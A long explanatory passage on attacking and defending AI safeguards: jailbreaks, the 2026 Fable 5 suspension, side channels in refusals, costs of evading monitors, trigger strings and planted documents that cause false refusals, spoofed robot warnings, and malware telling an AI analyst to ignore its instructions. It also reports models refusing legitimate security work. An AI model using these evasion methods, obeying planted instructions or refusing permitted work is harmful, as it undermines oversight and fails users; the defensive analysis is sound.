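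Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. The results partly support him. Even the most resistant question appeared in four successful reports, where success meant obtaining half the detail, so the participants as a group had obtained answers to all ten. Attackers who share narrow jailbreaks may not need a universal one. However, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers scored well because they were long or because the question had been reworded into something harmless, and would have been less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest.

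The term "universal jailbreak" also has no fixed definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a jailbreak that works on a majority of the target questions, but their results count only attacks that answered all eight. The one high-risk attack found against their final system answered at least six of the eight with half the detail, so it arguably meets the looser definition.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

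In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government came into dispute over this distinction. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 with guards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

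Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it called narrow and described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every developer.

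Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry, including its own, was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring. It had begun to keep customers' data for 30 days, partly to support this monitoring. Monitoring is a different kind of layer from a guard because it can expose an attacker after an attack has worked.

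Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The first statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

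The government lifted the restrictions that day, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. He didn't say whether they had accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised concerns with officials about the capabilities of advanced models in general, rather than about Anthropic. Most of the technical detail therefore comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

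Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new guard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure applies only to that technique.

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relies on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets the guards to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak has to get through this margin before it reaches anything dangerous. It calls a jailbreak minor if it stays within the margin, narrow but harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. It classes Amazon's finding as minor. The comparison with weaker models supports this, because an attacker gains little from an answer that Haiku 4.5 would also give.

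However, narrowness is less reassuring in computer security than in chemistry, because an intruder may need only one working exploit, while a would-be poisoner may need ten good answers. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale allows for this difference by making breadth one of four criteria, along with how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone else could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the gain over existing tools. A jailbreak that produced a single exploit beyond the reach of any other tool would score high on gain and low on breadth, and the June proposal has no rule for which should count for more.

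## What a defence reveals when it blocks

Even when a guard blocks an attack, the attacker can learn a little about the rule behind it from each visible refusal, delay or error message, and a lot if they can keep trying.

The sender of a blocked request may learn where the boundary lies between allowed and blocked requests, which component blocked it, or something about the data that the defence protects. Suppose the email assistant refuses to forward a file. If a slightly different request goes through, the boundary lies between the two requests. If the refusal came at once, the input guard probably caused it, because the output guard has nothing to score until the planning model has written an answer. If the error message includes the reason for the refusal, such as the file's mention of a confidential merger, the sender also learns about the merger.

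Designers can make each reply less informative, but a system that refuses only some requests always reveals which ones it refuses. A reply of "allowed" or "blocked" carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Twenty such replies can in principle distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so the strength of the defence also depends on how many replies one sender can collect.

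An attacker who knows which component blocked a request can attack the layers one at a time, so McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look the same. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), by the security company Mindgard with Lancaster University, reports that outsiders needed only 40 prompts to detect whether a system had a guard, and made no errors across 162 configurations. It also reports that they could tell the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals.

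### A filter that discloses what it protects

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) define a privacy side channel as a part of the system around a model that lets an attacker learn much more about private data than the model alone would reveal. The name comes from cryptography, where attackers have used error messages and timing differences to get around sound encryption.

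A filter meant to protect privacy can reveal what is in a model's training data. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, so some products compare each output with that data and block any match. If the filter is exact, a passage that the system prints cannot have been in the training data. If the system fails to print a passage that the model would otherwise almost certainly have produced, the passage probably was in the data.

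The researchers tried this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter. They took dated changes to a public software project and checked which ones Copilot could reproduce with the filter on. It reproduced every change they tested that was made after October 2021, which suggests that its training data ended then. The date matched the cutoff of other OpenAI models. It was not especially sensitive, but the researchers extracted it from a commercial product whose filter they could not inspect.

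A simulation had more serious results. The researchers added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the list of passages that a filter blocked for GPT-Neo, an open language model. Starting from the standard opening line of such a key file, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. GPT-Neo had never been trained on these keys, so the secret part could only have come from the filter. The success rate was also nearly the same for three sizes of the model. The set-up favoured the attacker, because the filter matched exact sequences and the number of queries was unlimited.

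Filters that act before training can leak information too. Developers usually delete near-duplicates from training data, because models memorise repeated items more easily. But this makes one record's survival depend on whether a similar record is present. Debenedetti and colleagues combined this step with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. Apart from a small allowance for failure, one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, where ε is a number that sets the limit. The training method guaranteed an ε of 1, or a factor of about 2.7. After the researchers planted 256 near-copies of one image, they measured an ε of at least 7.5 for the whole system, a factor of about 1,800.

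The mathematical guarantee was correct for the data that reached the training program, but it did not cover the earlier step of removing duplicates. The researchers still recommend that step, since leaving duplicates in exposes more private data than this attack does.

### What 660,000 queries cost

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an automated attack succeeded against two leading deployed classifiers with no feedback except whether each query was flagged. For each classifier, the attack took more than 600,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags would probably have closed ordinary accounts. The attack took months to develop, and both companies have since added measures against it. The institute doubts that better classifiers will be enough and recommends monitoring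 for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

Closing accounts that are flagged repeatedly could make the attack much more expensive, even if the guard doesn't improve. Suppose a company closes an account after 20 flags, and the guard flags half of an attacker's queries. Each account then lasts for about 40 queries, so 660,000 queries use up 16,500 accounts. If every account needs a phone number that costs a dollar, the accounts cost $16,500, about fifty times what the institute paid for that many queries.

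The calculation depends heavily on the price of an account. At two cents each, the accounts would add only $330. The calculation also depends on how often the guard flags the attacker's queries. If the guard flags 5% of them instead of half, 1,650 accounts are enough.

Some monitors need to collect evidence before they can judge an account, so an attacker can make some queries from each new account without being detected. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) gives the maximum number of detections as Q ÷ (k + 1), rounded down, where Q is the total number of queries and k is the number the monitor must store before it can judge the next one. With k set at 50, 660,000 queries trigger at most 12,941 detections. An attacker never needs many more accounts than that to make those queries, however good the monitor is at recognising an attack.

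A strict limit on flags also catches honest customers. If the guard flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a customer who sends only harmless ones will reach 20 flags after 40,000 requests on average. At 1%, it takes only 2,000, which a programmer working with an agent could send in a few weeks. Flags therefore have to expire, which helps attackers who are willing to go slowly. If flags expire after a month, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can collect 19 flags on each of them every month without losing an account. Collecting 330,000 flags this way takes more than 17 months, and the company may well have retrained its guard by then.

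Companies can try to link accounts by internet address, but many people may share one. If 5,000 staff and students at a university each send 20 requests a day from the same address, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% produces 50 false flags a day. A limit of 20 flags per address would cut off the whole university on the first day. An attacker can also spread queries over many addresses.

### How attackers beat earlier monitors

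The idea of examining queries together is older than today's chatbots. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that an attacker who can only query an image classifier has to send many similar images while building an adversarial input, so a defender who keeps a history of queries can look for them. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a typical system turns each query into a short description, compares it with the stored ones and raises an alarm if any is too close. One such system, Blacklight, cut the success rate of the best attacks of its time to as low as 0%.

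These results did not last. In the paper that introduced the defence, Chen and colleagues had already presented a way to disguise the queries. Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then raised attack success against recent monitors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), the improved attack used Blacklight's rejections as feedback, although those rejections were meant to stop attackers from learning.

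Making these monitors more sensitive creates false alarms, because harmless queries can resemble each other too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of consecutive stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes the same objection to any system that compares queries only in pairs.

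A monitor could avoid giving immediate feedback by gathering evidence silently and closing accounts later, perhaps once a week. An attacker who loses several hundred accounts at once can't easily tell which queries led to the closures. But the attack can continue until the accounts close, and an honest customer who loses an account learns just as little about the reason.

The problem is harder for language model monitors, because people can express the same request in very different words. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes monitors that examine a user's past requests and answers together, but acknowledges that attackers may switch accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this by monitoring requests from many accounts at once, and assumes that an attacker can open any number of them.

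Combining evidence across messages doesn't help if each message contains almost none. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested monitors that add up a harmfulness score over the course of a conversation. The monitors raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, because each message seemed polite and harmless. They also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations that counted as clean. The totals suggest that "clean" meant any conversation without a successful jailbreak, so it may include failed attacks, and some of the false alarms may have been justified.

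Probing a guard makes an attacker easier to notice. The attack in the institute's test needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and half the queries in the example above set off a flag. Evidence that monitors miss quiet attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they would miss this one.

### One user's queries, exposed to another

A monitor that compares queries from different users can reveal what those users sent. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an image filter that stored a fingerprint of every user's queries and rejected any new query too similar to a stored one. They sent it 1,000 images as if from ordinary users, then acted as an outsider trying to learn which of 2,000 images had already been sent. The filter rejected exactly the 1,000 it had already received, so the outsider was right about all 2,000, even though the filter stored only fingerprints and not the images themselves.

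If the monitor compares queries only within each account, outsiders learn nothing about other customers, but an attacker can evade it by opening more accounts. The researchers suggest an untested compromise in which the filter rejects a query only after a random number of similar ones. A monitor that closes accounts later instead of rejecting queries at once should also leak less. The company still has to keep its customers' queries, or some record of them, long enough to compare them.

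### Refusals that all look the same

Developers can hide which component objected, though not where the boundary lies, by giving every refusal the same wording and the same delay.

It is easy to give every refusal the same wording, but giving them all the same timing makes customers wait. Suppose the input guard can refuse within a tenth of a second, while the output guard may stop an answer after eight seconds. To hide which guard refused, the system has to delay every early refusal for at least eight seconds. It also can't show an answer while the model is writing it, because an answer that breaks off halfway would reveal that the output guard stopped it. Customers with harmless requests would therefore also have to wait for the complete answer. Random delays would add less waiting, but a sender who can repeat a request many times can average them out.

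The greater harm is to honest users who need to know why the system blocked them. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find security flaws in mobile software, gives an idea of how often legitimate security research can be blocked without explanation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, met at least one safety refusal in 25.0% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5. Every refusal used the same general error message, which gave no reason. With Opus 5, 31 of the 42 affected runs ended with a refusal. The 276 runs with three models from other developers had no such refusals, but they also used a different agent program.

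A researcher who gets a uniform block message can't tell whether to reword the request, remove a file, apply for special access or report a mistake. An attacker who knows the message's wording can still tell that the block came from the provider rather than from the model's own judgement.

A refusal might name a broad subject, such as "computer security", without identifying the component or passage that caused it. Designers can then give more information to the people who need it most. For example, a company could give fuller reasons to customers whose identity it has checked, or have staff explain the decision on appeal. Appeals are too slow to help an attacker who needs half a million replies.

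The risk of explaining a refusal also depends on who receives it. A detailed explanation helps the attacker in a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user who reads it. In a prompt injection, the explanation goes to the employee, and the outsider who sent the hostile invoice normally sees nothing. The assistant can therefore name the invoice it blocked at much less risk, as long as it doesn't send the outsider an automatic reply. The outsider could still buy the same product and study its explanations in private.

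### Refusals as a sign of vulnerable code

A refusal may also be useful to defenders. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, which the security company CrowdStrike published on 28 October 2026, claims that when guardrails stop a model from helping attackers, the block can point to a problem that defenders can act on. CrowdStrike calls this guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. The claim comes from a vendor, but the reasoning is plausible. If a model refuses because it has recognised an exploitable flaw, the refusal reveals that a flaw exists.

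A hypothetical example shows how informative such a signal might be. Suppose a company asks a model to review 1,000 files, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. The model refuses to continue on 60% of the flawed files and 10% of the sound ones, for a total of 12 + 98 = 110 refusals. About 11% of the refused files are flawed, compared with 2% of all files. It would therefore be useful for the company's security staff to check those 110 files early, but about nine in ten would be sound, and the check would miss eight flawed files.

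How well this works depends on what caused the refusal. A guard that scores only the request may block it over a word such as "exploit", and the refusal then reveals nothing about the code. A model that has read the code may refuse because of something in it. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes resisted legitimate security research on Cloudflare's own software, although the version it used lacked the additional safeguards of public models. These refusals came from the model itself, so they could in principle reflect what it had found in the code.

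The people who maintain a program could use the signal most easily, because they can run the same review on every file, record the refusals and have someone examine the refused files. Companies that depend on open-source software could do the same with code they didn't write. An attacker with a copy of the code could also do this and learn where to look, even though the model had refused to help. The model's developer could remove the signal by making the model refuse equally often on sound and flawed code, but the maintainers would then lose the warning and get even more unexplained refusals.

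## Defences made to block the wrong things

A refusal can point maintainers to a flaw only if something in the code caused it. Attackers can also cause refusals by adding text to harmless material until a guard blocks it, which is the reverse of evasion. In the earlier example, the saboteur was the competitor whose invoices the office assistant refused to handle.

Saboteurs, who want a defence to block harmless requests, have more freedom in what they write than evaders, who want to get harmful requests past it. An evader has to preserve the harmful request and still get a useful answer, while a saboteur only has to trigger the defence. HiddenLayer's EchoGram could make harmless messages look hostile and hostile ones look harmless. But saboteurs have to get their text into someone else's request, while evaders write their own, so the difficulty of sabotage depends mostly on getting that access.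 Causing a refusal can also be a way to evade detection. A malware author may want an AI analyst to refuse to examine a file, because the analyst then can't report what is in it.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a guard screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. That makes 99 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only 2% of its roughly 5,100 alarms are right. In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the guard catches and a its false-alarm rate, then:

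share of alarms that are right = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × a)

Because r is so small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching every harmful request would add one correct alarm, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise the share of correct alarms from 2% to about 17%.

A saboteur instead tries to cause more false alarms. Text that triggers the guard on another 0.5% of harmless requests adds about 5,000 alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls to 1%. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, their work grows from 425 hours to about 840. People who find that 99 of every 100 alarms are false will probably check less carefully or switch the guard off, which also makes evasion easier.

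### Thirty characters that block almost every request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how much text an attacker needs. They assumed the victim's program adds a stored template to each request before sending it, and that the attacker can change this template. The attacker might do this by exploiting a flaw in the program or by publishing a template that people copy.

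The researchers call this prompt injection, but the inserted text need not contain an instruction. It can be a short, nearly meaningless string with fragments that the guard associates with harm. The researchers used a search program to find such strings, then tried them on ordinary questions, programming tasks and maths problems that the search had not used. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that each model rejected. The Llama Guard models are separate guards, while the figures for Vicuna and the two GPT models are those models' own refusals.

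| Model | White-box access, text at the end of the request | White-box access, text at a random place | Black-box access, text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | no figure |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | no figure |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 99.9% | 94.3% | no figure |
| GPT-3.5 | not possible | not possible | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | not possible | not possible | 15.5% |

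Attackers with white-box access who placed the string at the end needed 28 to 42 characters on average. Strings limited to English words needed 30 characters to make Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. Banning a list of toxic words hardly helped that guard, which still blocked 97.6% of requests when the strings contained none of those words. Short requests were easier to get blocked than long ones, presumably because the inserted string made up more of the guard's input.

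It was easier to trigger false alarms in the newest Llama Guard than in the first, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have neglected the problem. They suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons before it answers, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't normally reason at length. Strings built on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2, which comes from a related base model, block 65.8% of requests, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%.

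The researchers tried two existing mitigations, one that makes random changes to the input and one that adds text tuned to counteract the attack. Both made the attack less successful, but neither was usable. Even with no attack under way, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. In the example of a million requests, it would miss at least 70 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 100,000 harmless ones.

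The attack's weakness is that the attacker must be able to edit files on the victim's computer. Someone with that access could break the program instead, though a crash would be easier to notice than a run of refusals. Anyone who inspects the template can also find the attacker's text and delete it.

### One planted document for each question

An attacker can sabotage an AI assistant without access to the victim's computer if the assistant searches documents that outsiders can write, such as a public encyclopedia or a forum. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) showed that a single "blocker" document could stop a system that retrieves documents from answering a particular question. They also found that existing safety metrics for language models didn't capture this weakness.

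Early versions of the attack were crude. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted openly malicious instructions so that the model's safety training would make it refuse. In a later comparison, this blocked answers to 68% to 75% of questions on the older Llama-3-8B but at most 5.6% on GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the planted instruction and answered.

That comparison comes from *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose attack drops the instruction altogether. The attacker's document presents the answer to a harmless question as something that safety or the law forbids disclosing. For example, a false record of a court order can make a simple question about someone's identity look like a request to break the law, so the model refuses for what seems a good reason. The attacker adds one document per question, never queries the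 target, and develops the document on a substitute system with a different model.

The researchers tested the attack on nine models, using 200 questions from each of three public collections. An attack succeeded if the model refused or said it was unable to answer a question that it could answer without the planted document. Success rates ranged from 46% to 95%. On GPT-5.2 they were 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% for the three collections. Much of the difference between collections came from the search program, which retrieved the planted document for 82%, 71% and 100% of the questions. These figures suggest that when GPT-5.2 received the document, it failed to answer about 93% to 97% of the time.

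The next table shows how six defences changed the results for GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the user's question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Screen retrieved text with a prompt-injection detector | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Drop documents that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
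| Screen new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screen new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The injection detector had little to detect because the document contained no instructions. The relevance filter did little to protect the first two collections because the attacker had written the document to be relevant. Filtering could even help the attack slightly by removing honest documents and leaving the planted one. Checking each refusal a second time changed almost nothing, since the checker saw the same plausible excuse for refusing in the document. A company therefore can't correct these refusals by having another model review the same evidence.

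Switching to another model doesn't reliably protect against the attack either. Documents developed on Llama-3-8B worked on 83.3% of questions against GPT-5.2, more than on Llama-3-8B itself. Across all pairs of models, success ranged from 42% to 91%. The researchers attribute this to developers training their models to refuse the same kinds of request, which would give them a shared weakness, much like the guards trained on the same jailbreaks. This explanation fits the results, but the successes include answers such as "I can't tell", which a model may give simply because the documents contradict each other.

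GPT-5.2 also wrote the planted documents and judged whether an answer was a refusal. When five weaker models wrote the documents without help from GPT-5.2's earlier successes, the documents still stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 42% to 66% of the first collection's questions, so the attack doesn't depend on a leading model. Each document took about nine model calls. The attacker's main difficulty is predicting the questions. Blocking a thousand different questions takes roughly a thousand documents, and the collection's maintainers may notice them being added.

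A system could try to find the document responsible. After a refusal, it would run the question again five times, leaving out a different one of the five retrieved documents each time. If it answers only when one particular document is missing, that document caused the refusal. An attacker could respond by planting two documents, so that leaving out either one still leaves the other to cause a refusal. The method would also override genuine warnings, because a real court order in the collection would produce the same result as a false one.

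### Robots that stop for false warnings

The same conflict is more dangerous when the warning concerns someone's physical safety. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulated a household robot whose actions a vision-language model chooses. The model receives a picture of the scene, the task and a transcript of the microphone's audio. An attacker with a hidden loudspeaker or access to the speech-recognition service adds a short warning of the kind anyone might shout.

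They tested four models with seven versions of the robot's standing instructions, including an undefended baseline. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of trials in which the robot stopped. The second is the share with any disruption, including needless calls for human help and replies that acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task. All figures are for the five most effective warnings.

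| Instruction about sounds | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust them (no defence) | 71% / 77% | 70% / 70% | 45% / 45% | 84% / 96% |
| Act only on registered voices | 39% / 44% | 41% / 75% | 57% / 59% | 94% / 100% |
| Check against the camera | 13% / 31% | 10% / 11% | 71% / 71% | 28% / 86% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop | 12% / 53% | 8% / 25% | 32% / 34% | 45% / 100% |
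| Reason through four checks first | 12% / 21% | 14% / 14% | 34% / 34% | 28% / 100% |
| Require three signals in five seconds | 0% / 39% | 0% / 5% | 30% / 32% | 6% / 87% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 5% / 5% | 2% / 27% | 30% / 34% | 10% / 98% |

No instruction worked on all four models, and telling InternVL to check against the camera made it stop more often than it did with no defence. Counting stops is not enough, as the second figures show. When Qwen was told to distrust audio, it rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it used its turn to reply that it had heard the warning and would ignore it. Qwen also did this often when there was no attack. Steinberg and Gal give inconsistent figures for how often, and attribute only 31.5 percentage points of the 98% to the false warnings.

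Several of the defences failed because the model couldn't do what the instruction required. It can't recognise a registered voice from a transcript or use a camera to disprove a claim that a motor is overheating. The overheating warning stopped robots more often than any other description of a hazard. Models also treated different warnings as confirming each other, which would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sources. Two different warnings stopped InternVL in 65.8% of trials, while the same warning given twice stopped it in 35.8%.

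Distrusting all audio gave some of the lowest stop rates, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. The defence may not be the only cause, because spoken descriptions of hazards generally seldom stopped these robots. Averaged over all models and instructions, a warning about a small child stopped the robot in only 2% of trials.

The dilemma doesn't depend on those percentages. If a frightened visitor and a hidden loudspeaker produce the same words, and the model has no other information, it must respond to both the same way. Suppose ignoring a true warning costs $100,000 on average and a needless stop costs $20. Stopping for every warning is then cheaper as long as there are fewer than 5,000 false warnings for each true one. Someone with a cheap loudspeaker can therefore cause thousands of needless stops for each true warning before ignoring warnings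 becomes cheaper, and ignoring a true one would still be just as dangerous.

Safety training doesn't seem to be the cause here, although Li's team gave it as the explanation for retrieval systems. A version of Qwen with its safety training largely removed stopped about as often as the ordinary version (14.5% of trials against 13.8%). Models learn from ordinary text that people stop when someone shouts a warning, so a developer can't solve the problem by using a less cautious model.

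More information could resolve the dilemma. A temperature sensor in the motor can show that a claim of overheating is false, and an emergency button or a voice check before transcription can show who gave a warning. Steinberg and Gal recommend authenticated audio and hardware safety switches, but they leave testing them to future work. Authentication may also fail when the first person to see the danger is a visitor whose voice nobody has registered. A robot could slow down for an unverified warning and stop for a verified one. The instruction to become cautious is similar, and with it the attacker mostly disrupted the robot instead of stopping it.

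### Defences that learn from attacks

If a defence learns from the traffic it receives, the saboteur can change the defence itself, not just what it reads. The damage then continues after the hostile input has gone.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack that makes network defences against worms (programs that spread from computer to computer) block legitimate traffic. These defences collect suspicious traffic, extract a pattern that the samples share (a signature) and block everything that matches it. In an allergy attack, the attacker first behaves suspiciously enough for the system to start collecting samples, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic. The resulting signature also matches legitimate traffic, so the system denies service to legitimate users even though every component works as designed.

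Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did the same to SpamBayes, a popular filter that an office might retrain every week on its incoming mail. Apart from a correction for rare words, it gives each word w the score:

score(w) = share of spam containing w ÷ (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

Suppose an office trains the filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a supplier's name appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. The name's score is 0. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing the name. It now appears in 2.0% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91. The same attack on a more common word, found in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, would raise its score only from 0.20 to 0.42. The filter combines the scores of the words that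 most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail, so a few rare names can determine how a message is classified.

The attacker can train the filter to block the wrong messages without corrupting the labels, because the hostile messages really are spam and staff label them correctly.

In one experiment, the attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online discussions. When they made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misjudged 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues note that a victim might then switch the filter off, letting the spammer's ordinary advertisements through. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were so long. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, and a simple check on message length would have caught it.

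A targeted version needs far less text. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing its rivals' names and products, so that the filter hides their bids. When the attacker guessed half of the words in a rival's email and sent 100 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misjudged that email 32% of the time. When the attacker sent more messages, guessing 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 emails tested.

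The researchers tried two defences. The first tests whether adding a message to a small training set makes the filter worse at recognising legitimate mail, and discards the message if it does. This test caught every message from the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't distinguish targeted attack messages from ordinary spam, because the rival's bid hadn't arrived yet and so wasn't among the test emails. The second defence resets the thresholds after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure".

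Developers of guard models also retrain them on newly found attacks. Anthropic's new guard for Claude Fable 5 blocked more harmless programming requests as a side effect. A saboteur could try to cause this deliberately, for instance by submitting many jailbreaks that use the vocabulary of one profession, in the hope that the retrained guard will block requests from its members. Whether this would work depends on how much harmless text from that profession the developer includes in the training data.

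Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on new examples, can make it refuse harmless requests. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten examples of an assistant refusing a harmless request, it refused 57.4% of ordinary requests. With 20 examples that taught it to refuse when a certain innocuous sentence was present, it refused 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing 2.3% and 12.5% respectively. These models answered users directly instead of guarding another model. The attacker also needs a way into the training data, as an insider or by publishing a dataset that others download. The test doesn't show what ten such examples would do among thousands of good ones.

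### Appeals and limits on automatic responses

A person who reviews an appeal can correct a false alarm if they have information the guard lacked. For example, an employee can phone the supplier whose invoice the assistant refused. But a saboteur who can cause thousands of false alarms can also fill the appeals queue, and the office may miss a payment date while it waits. Appeals are also too slow for a robot that has stopped mid-task.

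Automatic punishments need more caution than individual blocks. If a company closes an account after 20 flags, as in the previous section's example, a string hidden in a victim's template that triggers the guard on 97% of requests would close the victim's account after about 21 requests. The company could use the flag count to trigger a staff review instead of closure, or count only flags caused by text that the account holder typed. For the second option, its program would have to keep that text separate from templates and retrieved documents.

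Companies can also delay new rules. F5's *Working with Attack Signatures*, a manual for a firewall that protects web applications, describes a staging period that lasts seven days by default. During that period, matches with a new signature produce suggestions for staff, who can disable the signature if it matches legitimate traffic. A staging period would expose many allergy attacks before they did harm. But it also leaves the site without the new rule for a week, which is a long time if the rule is meant to stop a worm that is already spreading. Like the spam researchers' test, it can also miss a targeted attack, because a rule aimed at next month's bids will match nothing this week.

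### Failing open or closed

Designers must also decide what happens when a guard crashes, becomes overloaded or returns no clear verdict. The system can fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, blocking everything. Attackers who can cause the failure will exploit either choice, as the earlier example of the crashed paraphraser showed.

The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so it can differ between actions within the same system. If the email assistant's guard fails, the assistant might still add up invoices for an employee, but hold any message to an unfamiliar outside address until someone has checked it, because a delayed email usually does less harm than a leaked one. Stopping is often safe for a robot, but not while it is helping someone down the stairs.

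Applying the guard only to risky actions also makes a larger share of its alarms correct. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests in the earlier example involve sending something to an unfamiliar address, and that these include all 100 harmful requests. A guard with the same error rates that screens only those 20,000 still catches 99 harmful requests, but it raises about 100 false alarms instead of 5,000. About half of its alarms are then correct, and staff could check all of them in about 17 hours. This benefit disappears if harmful requests can also do damage through the 980,000 actions that nobody screens.

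## Text planted to steer the other side's AI

If a company's security staff use a language model to examine suspicious files, an attacker can put text in a malicious file to steer that model. The company can do the same to intruders who use a language model to break in, because the intruders' model reads whatever the company's computers send back. The law lets attackers and defenders do different things with this technique, and different people are harmed if the wrong model reads the text.

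### Malware that addresses the analyst

Programs can contain text that a computer never executes, such as programmers' comments, but a language model checking a program for malware reads that text too. The earliest known attempts to exploit this asked the model to call the program safe. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, in early June 2025. The program contained a message telling any AI reading it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the message. The program seemed half finished, so it may have been an experiment.

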